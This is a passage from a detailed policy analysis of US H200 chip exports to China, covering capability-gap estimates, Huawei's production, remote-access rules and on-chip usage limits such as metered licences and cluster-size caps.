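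The number of agents the chips could support also depends on the model's size. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, they could support about 2 million. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of its model, reports 104 billion active parameters, which reduces the number to about 950,000. A developer with the same model and a tenth of the chips could run about 95,000 agents.

A country that buys only inference chips can still use them to improve its AI models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued in 2025 that US export rules dated from a time when inference played little part in making frontier models. Developers now also use inference to generate training data, and a finished model can give better answers if it generates more reasoning first. When IFP made this argument, Nvidia was about to ship 1.3 million H20 chips to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia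 could then sell the H20 to China with few restrictions. The chip was slow at training, but IFP calculated that it was 20% faster at inference than the H100, which the United States had banned from sale to China.

IFP added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each one that went to China took manufacturing capacity from American buyers. On that view, a sale narrows the American lead by giving China more computing power and leaving American buyers with less. The argument is now somewhat weaker for the H200s in storage in Hong Kong, which currently add nothing to China's computing power, but other buyers still lost the capacity used to make them.

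IFP proposed controls based on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, because that speed often limits inference. It also recommended location checks to catch smuggling through third countries, but did not offer them as a reason to sell to China.

### Chinese models trained on lawfully bought chips

DeepSeek is the best-known example of premise 3. The success of its R1 model surprised many American policymakers. According to IFP, the company trained V3 and R1 largely on Nvidia chips, and the vast majority were H800s and H20s that the United States had allowed Chinese firms to buy, rather than smuggled chips. The H800, a modified H100, was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

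Chips that were bought lawfully can still be used unlawfully. American rules barred the export of certain chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", defined as a cluster above set performance thresholds. IFP judged that the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 had probably broken this rule, and that Tencent had very likely broken it too, with H20s. It also calculated that, to stay within the limit, the three companies would have to spread the 1.3 million H20s over almost 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 chips. Nvidia disclosed soon afterwards that the government had told it the exports violated the rule. A restriction like this could make premise 3 false on paper. But the buyers were suspected of connecting too many chips together, and every one of those chips could have passed a location check.

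DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese developers' behaviour supports this claim, though an executive might exaggerate a shortage. Epoch AI expects these developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

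There is at least one large exception. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Cunningham considers this technically feasible. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can complete a very large training run without Nvidia chips, but it performs worse than the leading models, so the choice of chip may still matter.

Outsiders also can't always tell which chips a model used or how the developer got them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), written when Kimi K3 appeared, mentions that K3 might reflect American technology through smuggled Nvidia chips or training on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek's early models are therefore much better evidence for the objection than K3.

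### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, measures the gap by giving American and Chinese models the same tests. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a statistical method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

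p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the ability of the model and δⱼ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI fitted these numbers to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On CAISI's published scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4's overall ability was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own selection of tests had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some private tests, which developers could not easily have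 prepared a model for.

The next overall rating was slightly better for China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that a model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber skills it matched a four-month-old model from Anthropic. These gaps are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed US models by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average.

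Other measures make the gap look much smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance was 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. Such small differences can be consistent with a lag of several months, because a test on which every good model scores near the maximum can't show how much they differ. In CAISI's May results, V4 scored 97% on one set of math problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private software test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

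Kimi K3, released on 16 July, set off the strongest claims that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes the remaining gap as "a matter of weeks". The Decoder reported that, by early assessments, K3 equalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but fell short of the best American models. The only official tests covered cyber skills. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but on average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

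American companies have released stronger models since then. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate from the mid-year evidence, and the lag may well have grown during the autumn.

### Do better algorithms make chips matter less?

Kimi K3 is also the best evidence against premise 1. The Decoder reports that a week before K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot then came close to the frontier with about 300 employees. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, responded that Western policy and investment rested on the single assumption that computing power determines capability. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told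 the World Economic Forum earlier in the year, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Zhang said the shortage had forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency.

The size of the gap partly supports Somaia. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training runs take about 17 months to grow tenfold. If computing alone determined capability, a developer with a tenth of the computing should be about 17 months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and its Chinese competitor MiniMax combined, yet the measured lag is less than half the expected 17 months. The comparison is crude because spending isn't the same as the size of a training run, but something other than computing is clearly helping Chinese developers.

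Epoch AI doubts one explanation, that Chinese developers invent better methods faster than their American competitors, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing and some inventions help more in larger runs. Another explanation it considers is that Chinese developers copy American methods. They do, but American companies can copy theirs too, particularly when the Chinese developer publishes its model. Even a developer that copied perfectly would need several months for a new training run, and the American company would make further progress in that time.

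Epoch AI finds the third explanation, distillation, the most convincing. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which Epoch AI thinks may let it reach similar abilities with several times less computing. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%. Epoch AI concludes that the three factors together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing, though it says the evidence is limited.

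Distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone, because a Chinese developer can gain capability by training on the outputs of an American company's models, without any chip changing hands. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of doing this through millions of exchanges with its models.

However, additional chips are still useful to an efficient developer. A method that halves the computing needed for a given model also lets the developer train a better model with the chips it already has. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies respond to such savings by training smarter models rather than cutting their spending. If that is right, Moonshot's efficiency makes 100,000 H200s more valuable to China, because they would go to developers who had learned to get more out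 of each chip. Zhang's account also implies that Moonshot would have used more computing if it could have got it.

Efficiency matters more when the seller is worried about a particular level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. A chip restriction that keeps an ability out of a rival's reach this year may therefore fail to do so next year. It can still keep the rival behind, as long as the seller's own companies keep using their larger supply of chips.

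A moderate version of Premise 1 therefore holds. Computing power is one of several main inputs to AI development, so a large sale would help Chinese developers. But nobody can say with confidence how many months of the gap a given number of chips would close.

### The military and the lead

Some critics of the sales, including Representative Mast, worry about both military use of the chips and losing the American lead in AI. Different evidence is needed to assess each of these worries.

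An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which focuses on America's lead in AI, argues that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could then build some of the largest AI data centres in the world, catch up with the leading American models, and set up data centres abroad to compete with American ones. Three million was a plausible number, since companies had applied to ship 3.4 million chips, but it is more than three times what BIS approved. The forecast therefore applies to a policy of nearly unrestricted sales.

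Amodei links the two worries. In the same essay, he argued that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, and that export controls could decide whether China got them. If China did, he thought, both countries would have such AI, and China might gain a commanding lead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. In January 2026, he compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check his argument against other evidence. IFP and CFR, which don't sell AI models, reach similar conclusions.

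Some military jobs may need very few chips. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 16 H200s, or two ordinary servers. On the assumptions used above, those 16 chips could run about 150 agents. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by late July, so an army would not need the company's help. K3 completed an entire simulated network attack, with no active defenders, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese armed forces could probably get 16 chips under any export policy, and neither a location check nor a ban on large sales would do much to prevent this.

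Larger sales would help with military work that needs many agents at once, such as searching thousands of networks for weaknesses or sorting surveillance data about millions of people. They would also help if the armed forces needed a better model than any that Chinese developers can now train. In both cases the military benefit comes from the same computing power that would narrow the American lead.

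## What would the rival have without the sale?

With 100,000 H200s, a Chinese company could train a larger model than any known Chinese model. But it might have done much of that training anyway, on Huawei chips or on Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia. The effect of a sale on test 3, the growth of the rival's frontier AI, therefore depends on the uplift, meaning the computing power the sale adds to what the rival would otherwise have, and not on the total number of chips sold.

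### The uplift formula

The uplift from a sale is

uplift = chips sold − domestic chips displaced − foreign chips or rented computing that the buyer would otherwise have obtained.

All the terms are in H200 equivalents, so a chip with half the speed of an H200 counts as 0.5. Many researchers use H100 equivalents instead. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, so the units are interchangeable on that measure, but the H200's faster memory makes it more useful for inference.

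A sale displaces a domestic chip only if China as a whole ends up with one fewer domestic chip. Suppose Tencent buys an H200 instead of an Ascend, Huawei's accelerator. If other customers are waiting, one of them takes the Ascend and the sale displaces nothing. The sale displaces one chip if Huawei can't sell the Ascend or never makes it. The last term covers both smuggled and rented chips.

The table applies the formula to the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China, counting each as one H200. The amounts subtracted are illustrative.

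| Assumptions | Domestic chips displaced | Other computing replaced | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei sells all it can make, and buyers have no other source | 0 | 0 | 880,000 |
| Huawei sells all it can make, but buyers would have rented half as much abroad | 0 | 440,000 | 440,000 |
| Huawei has chips to spare, and buyers would have rented half as much abroad | 300,000 | 440,000 | 140,000 |
| As above, and the lost customers also slow Huawei's growth for years | 700,000 | 440,000 | −260,000 |

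In the last row, China ends up with less computing power than if the United States had refused to sell. But China can use the H200s immediately, while the Huawei chips it would lose would not have appeared until, say, 2028 or 2030. The sale could therefore increase China's computing power for several years before reducing it.

### How many accelerators can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, far more than the maximum of 200,000 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress in June of that year. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, and the company expects to ship the same number, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

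These chips are weaker than Nvidia's. In 8-bit arithmetic, the new Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as an H100. Epoch AI counts the 1.5 million chips as equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce this year. BIS approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, so the approved sales could have roughly doubled the new computing power that China gets from Huawei in a year.

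The conversion relies on specifications, and Huawei's chips may do worse in practice because their software is less mature. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates the older Ascend 910C at about 77% of an H100 by its specifications. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If all of Huawei's chips fell short of their specifications by the same proportion, this year's output would be equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

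Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates the Ascend 950PR higher than Epoch AI does, placing it between the H100 and the H200. The two probably differ because they compare different types of arithmetic. The 950PR performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, about as many as an H100 performs in 8-bit, and the H100 doesn't support 4-bit natively. Four-bit arithmetic is more useful for inference than for training, so Epoch AI's lower figure better reflects what Huawei's chips add to training.

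Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make millions of Ascend processors with 20,000 silicon wafers a month, a third of its estimated advanced capacity for 2026. But each finished accelerator also needs fast memory, and CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has only recently begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 consists of:

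- 750,000 chips with slower memory, which Huawei designed mainly for processing prompts;
- 430,000 chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make around 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, hardly more than now and about 1% of Nvidia's output. But Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories.

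As long as memory supply limits Huawei's production, losing a customer to Nvidia doesn't reduce the number of chips Huawei can make. Huawei also appears to have more customers than it can serve. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. A seller should therefore assume that an H200 delivered this year or next displaces few domestic chips, perhaps none.

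Displacement is more likely in inference than in training. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Chinese chips are real competitors in inference but still fall short in training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

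### Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk added up the accelerators that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented by early 2026.

| Source | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented or otherwise used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
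| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from how much computing Chinese models need, and got nearly the same figure. A reader pointed to a Chinese official's statement that the country had 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second of AI computing at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. The total is therefore probably about right, but the split between the sources is much less certain, and ChinaTalk calls its figure for remote access "the mother of all uncertainties".

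Adding 880,000 H200s would increase that total by 31% before any subtraction. Rented computing is the largest source in the table, so it could affect the uplift most.

Most of the rented chips appear to be in Southeast Asia, but Chinese companies rent in Europe too. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, and the British company Nscale to use a data centre in Norway. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for its American share offering did not directly mention ByteDance. *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a later *Financial Times* report that Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, and that Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

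A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so ByteDance's chips in Norway are equivalent to about 5,000 H200s. If a GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, the chips Tencent leases in Indonesia are equivalent to at least 15,000 H200s, more than the roughly 10,000 it received in August.

Message delays probably wouldn't stop Chinese developers from using such distant chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts that they can. During training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the developer in China only has to start the run and monitor it. Chinese rules against sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

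The seller also keeps more control over rented chips than over sold ones. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that cloud providers already measure their customers' use for billing and can in principle cut it off at any time. If Tencent gave up 10,000 rented chips and bought 10,000 of the same kind, the uplift would be zero, but the United States would have lost a way to cut off Tencent's access.

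### The November rule on remote access

Washington began to close this route in 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. By 12 November, Chinese companies were trying to rent more before any restrictions arrived, according to three people quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

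The new rule took effect a week later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

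Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H200s,

or roughly 300 B200s. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway are far above it. Data centres that already provided such a service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

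The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok's users. The same chips could train a language model, so BIS will have to rely on what the data centre and its customer tell it, unless it can find out what the chips are doing.

A customer might also split its work among several providers to keep each rental under the threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, which should catch some of this, but it might miss a customer who rents 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated companies. Members of IST's working group had warned that if a developer could spread a job over ten clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold at a tenth of the size of job they wanted to control. That would bring many more ordinary users under scrutiny.

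Closing the rental route would increase the uplift from selling chips. If a Chinese company can rent 10,000 H200 equivalents in Malaysia, selling it 10,000 H200s may mostly replace the rented chips. Once it can't rent them, the same sale gives it 10,000 more chips than it would otherwise have had. Tang and Tran expect demand to shift both ways between owned and rented chips, and warn that tighter cloud rules could also encourage smuggling. BIS should therefore not reuse an uplift estimate made before November when it reviews new H200 licences.

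### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales argue that refusing to sell would help Huawei in the long run. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang said in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He thinks the United States made the same mistake with 5G mobile networks. In his Senate statement two days later, Huang said that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, but that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers.

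Trump administration officials have made similar arguments. In July 2025, when the chip at issue was the weaker H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the limits on remote access, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also states a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

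The argument depends on software as well as revenue. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, improved partly because leading AI developers kept finding faults for Nvidia to fix. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had much less of this help. If Chinese developers can't get Nvidia chips, they have to make CANN work, and Epoch AI thinks their feedback could start the same cycle of improvement for Huawei.

If Huawei really could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, a sale of 880,000 H200s would only have to reduce that year's output by 5% to 7% to offset the chips sold. But China would have been using the H200s for up to four years by then. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the seller values its lead now compared with its lead in 2030. People who expect decisive advances in AI in the next few years, as Dario Amodei does, will give the early chips much more weight.

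It is also doubtful that selling H200s would reduce Huawei's output at all. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy helps Chinese companies overcome their shortage of computing power in the short term but "does not appear to be altering China's push to indigenize its AI stack". They suggest that the imports may temporarily fill the gap while China's own production grows. Their memo appeared in February 2026, a month after BIS formalised the policy, so they were judging Beijing's plans and could not have measured the effect of any deliveries.

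Earlier sales support their conclusion. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Huawei still increased production to 800,000 Ascends in 2025. Production might have grown faster without competition from the H20, but the sales didn't stop Huawei from building an alternative.

Huang can cite Huawei's results this year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, based on existing orders, while H200 shipments stall. This shows that Huawei gains customers when Nvidia is absent. But Washington had approved the H200s, and the Chinese government was mainly responsible for keeping them out.

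### Beijing's import policy

Tom's Hardware reported in August that Chinese companies need case-by-case approval to buy H200s from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency. Because of these restrictions, Nvidia could not sell every H200 covered by its American licences and took a related charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, according to its quarterly filing.

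Tang and Tran cite reports that officials have made some approvals conditional on buying domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio, and have told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. If the ratio means 70 domestic chips for every 30 foreign ones, Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends would allow about 640,000 imports. Such a rule would also protect Huawei's sales. If Huawei had unsold stock, a company might buy extra Ascends to qualify for H200s, and the uplift would then be larger than the sale.

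The government has several likely motives. It has long wanted to depend less on American technology, which would be expensive to abandon later, and it suspects that American chips might contain back doors. Tang and Tran add that it may be using import approvals as a bargaining tool in its wider dealings with the United States, or taking time to settle its policy.

These restrictions are strong evidence against the hope that sales will make China dependent on Nvidia. Beijing can decide how many H200s its companies use and can require them to keep buying from Huawei. The Chinese government is therefore already giving Huawei a protected market, even without an American refusal to sell.

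The restrictions are poor evidence that Chinese companies don't want the chips. Companies asked the United States to approve 3.4 million of them, and H200 servers have sold at high prices on the mainland's unofficial market. The rush to rent computing capacity in November also suggests that these companies were still short of it.

The restrictions also don't show that H200s would mostly displace domestic chips. If officials admit H200s for training and steer companies towards Chinese chips for inference, as *The Information* reported in July, they are letting in American chips where Huawei's are weakest. Each H200 would then displace very little, so its uplift would be close to one full chip. Beijing has kept the total uplift small so far by refusing H200s, but it could release the chips stored in Hong Kong whenever it decided it needed them, so the United States can't rely on China to limit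 the sale.

### What a seller would have to measure

To estimate the uplift, the United States would first need to know how many of the chips it sold are working. On-chip verification could help most with this, because signed replies would show roughly when the chips stored in Hong Kong came into use, and shipping records alone would not. The count would leave out any machines kept offline, and the Chinese government could block the replies.

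Estimating displacement would require figures for Huawei's output, unsold stock and waiting list, and for the supply of Chinese memory. Huawei has no reason to make its chips respond to an American server, so analysts have to rely on company reports, evidence of smuggling, and teardowns, in which engineers open a chip to see who made its parts.

Location checks can't show who is renting a chip, so the seller would need the cloud providers' customer records to find out. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say. Licence applications under the November rule should give BIS some of this information for rentals above the threshold.

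Even with all these figures, the seller would have to estimate what the buyers would have done without the sale, which no chip can record. It could look for clues in how they respond to changes in supply. If Chinese companies rented more computing or ordered more Ascends after Nvidia announced its halt in shipments on 17 November, that would suggest the H200s had been replacing whichever increased. But BIS restricted the rentals two days later, so it will be hard to tell which change the companies were responding to.

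## Can a chip limit what its owner does with it?

A seller who can't measure the uplift from a sale might still try to keep it small by selling chips that block certain kinds of work. Supporters of this idea propose usage limits, which are rules the chip itself enforces on how much it computes, which other chips it works with, or what kind of job it runs. These limits respond to the objection that a chip can stay exactly where its licence requires and still train the rival's best models. A working usage limit would affect the growth of the rival's frontier AI (test 3), which location checks barely affect. It would also have to leave the buyer with a chip worth paying for.

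### From an export rule to a chip design

The idea entered American export policy in October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that tightened the controls on chips, asked the public for technical solutions that would stop advanced accelerators from working together in large numbers to train powerful models. BIS said it could exempt chips with such a solution from the controls. Its example was a product containing up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data with the outside world at no more than 1 GB/s. The owner could still train small and medium-sized models. BIS wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, and it asked how long they would take, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them.

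In the same rule, BIS stopped using a simpler limit, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of the links between chips), to decide which chips to restrict, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia had designed the H800 to pass that test by making its links less than half as fast as the H100's, and DeepSeek still trained V3 on it. The 2023 example was far stricter, because 256 chips would have to share a single slow connection.

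Two American research organisations published fuller designs in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. RAND set out one design that metered a chip's use and another that limited which chips could work together at full speed. Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviews both among 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what engineers can build. Ansari complains that policy researchers often describe mature and speculative mechanisms as though they were equally ready.

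CNAS also proposed that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers access to export markets if they built specified security features. One possible reward was relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. A CNAS working paper from December 2024 suggested exempting exported chips with such features from new restrictions. In January 2026, BIS dropped the presumption of denial for the H200, a chip with no usage limit. Nvidia therefore got the reward without building the features, which removed one reason to build them.

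The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a penalty instead. The plan would keep the existing controls and extend them only to less secure chips. It would use metering, fixed groups of chips and slow outside links to make controlled chips less useful for prohibited work, but it doesn't offer China more chips in return.

### Metered licences

A metered licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of processing and no more. A typical design has five steps:

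1. The regulator writes a licence that names one chip and an amount of processing, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into it, and checks that nobody has loaded the same licence before.
3. The chip adds the amount to an internal allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip computes.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads another licence.

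In RAND's version, which it called Offline Licensing, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. A company with 100,000 unlicensed chips would still have the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a service that lets customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors.

A licence is a short piece of data, so the owner could carry it into a data centre that has no internet connection, where a location ping can't reach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer licences that expire. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop, but if the owner blocked a renewal, the chip would shut down when its current licence expired.

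This would help with test 4, because a seller who discovered a breach could withhold the next licence. How soon the chips stopped would depend on the size of the allowance. With 90 days' worth of processing left, the owner of 100,000 H200s could repeat the largest known Chinese training run a dozen times before the chips stopped.

The seller could make the allowance smaller. Suppose it wanted to hold that owner to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, the estimated size of Kimi K3's training run. At 40% utilisation, each H200 could do about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Its allowance would be

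2.4 × 10^25 / 100,000 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about 8% of what it could do. The buyer would have paid for 100,000 chips and received the use of about 8,000. A metered licence used like this amounts to a smaller sale, except that the seller can change the amount later.

Metering stands up well to clever training methods. The meter counts every operation, whether the chip is training a model or running one, and it makes no difference how fast the links between chips are. But for the same reason, it can't favour harmless work. If the seller allowed just enough processing to keep all 100,000 chips busy with inference, at the 10% utilisation assumed earlier, the total would be

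100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.10 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The owner could instead use all of it for training, in a run three times the size of K3's. A limit on each chip also doesn't limit how much processing goes into a single model, since the owner can pool the allowances of as many chips as it likes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a cap on processing may need cluster-size limits or a central licence server to prevent such pooling.

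Engineers could build the meter in several ways. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates a firmware version as easy to deliver to existing chips, within about a year, but low on security. The H100 already contains counters for FLOP, memory traffic and data sent to other chips, though Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because their designers meant them for debugging. A more ambitious design would place about 10,000 small security blocks across a new chip, each with its own allowance and able to disable a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. An owner with a laboratory might still be able to defeat any of these designs.

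### Cluster-size limits

A cluster-size limit lets a chip connect at full speed only to a fixed group of other chips. In BIS's example, each chip would hold a private key in tamper-proof silicon and use it to sign messages to the others in its group. The chips would open fast links only to partners whose signatures they recognised, and send all other traffic over a slower connection. RAND's Fixed Set design follows the same principle.

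The outside connection would be slow. In a typical data centre, each H200 has its own network connection of about 50 GB/s, whereas in BIS's example 256 of them would share 1 GB/s. BIS suggested that limiting traffic in one direction might be enough. Chips that train a model together have to send and receive large amounts of data, so a bottleneck in either direction slows the training.

One group of 256 H200s, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, can do

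256 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is about 1/390 of what 100,000 linked chips could do. A single group would need about 11 months to repeat Kimi K2's training and seven and a half years to repeat Kimi K3's. If the limit held and developers had to train each model within one group, the H200s would be of little use for training a new frontier model from scratch.

They would be as useful as ever for running one. The group has about 36 terabytes of fast memory, enough for 25 copies of K3 at 4 bits per parameter. With a model of 40 billion active parameters and the earlier assumption of 10% utilisation, it generates

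256 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.10 / (8 × 10^10) ≈ 316,000 tokens a second,

enough for about 6,300 agents at 50 tokens a second each. At roughly four bytes per token, that much text needs only 1.3 megabytes a second, about a thousandth of what the slow connection can carry. The owner of 100,000 chips could divide them into 390 groups and run about 2.5 million agents, the same number as without the limit.

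Much of a developer's research would also continue. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of a developer's computing, which implies that most of the rest goes to smaller jobs. Many of those would fit within 256 chips, and the company could run 390 such jobs at once. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, would usually fit too. Ansari reports that it typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. For a model like K3, that is under 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or at most 27 days' work for one group of 256 chips.

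A cluster-size limit therefore helps if the seller mainly fears that the rival will train a better model, but not if the seller fears what the rival could do with millions of copies of its current model.

### Training over slow links

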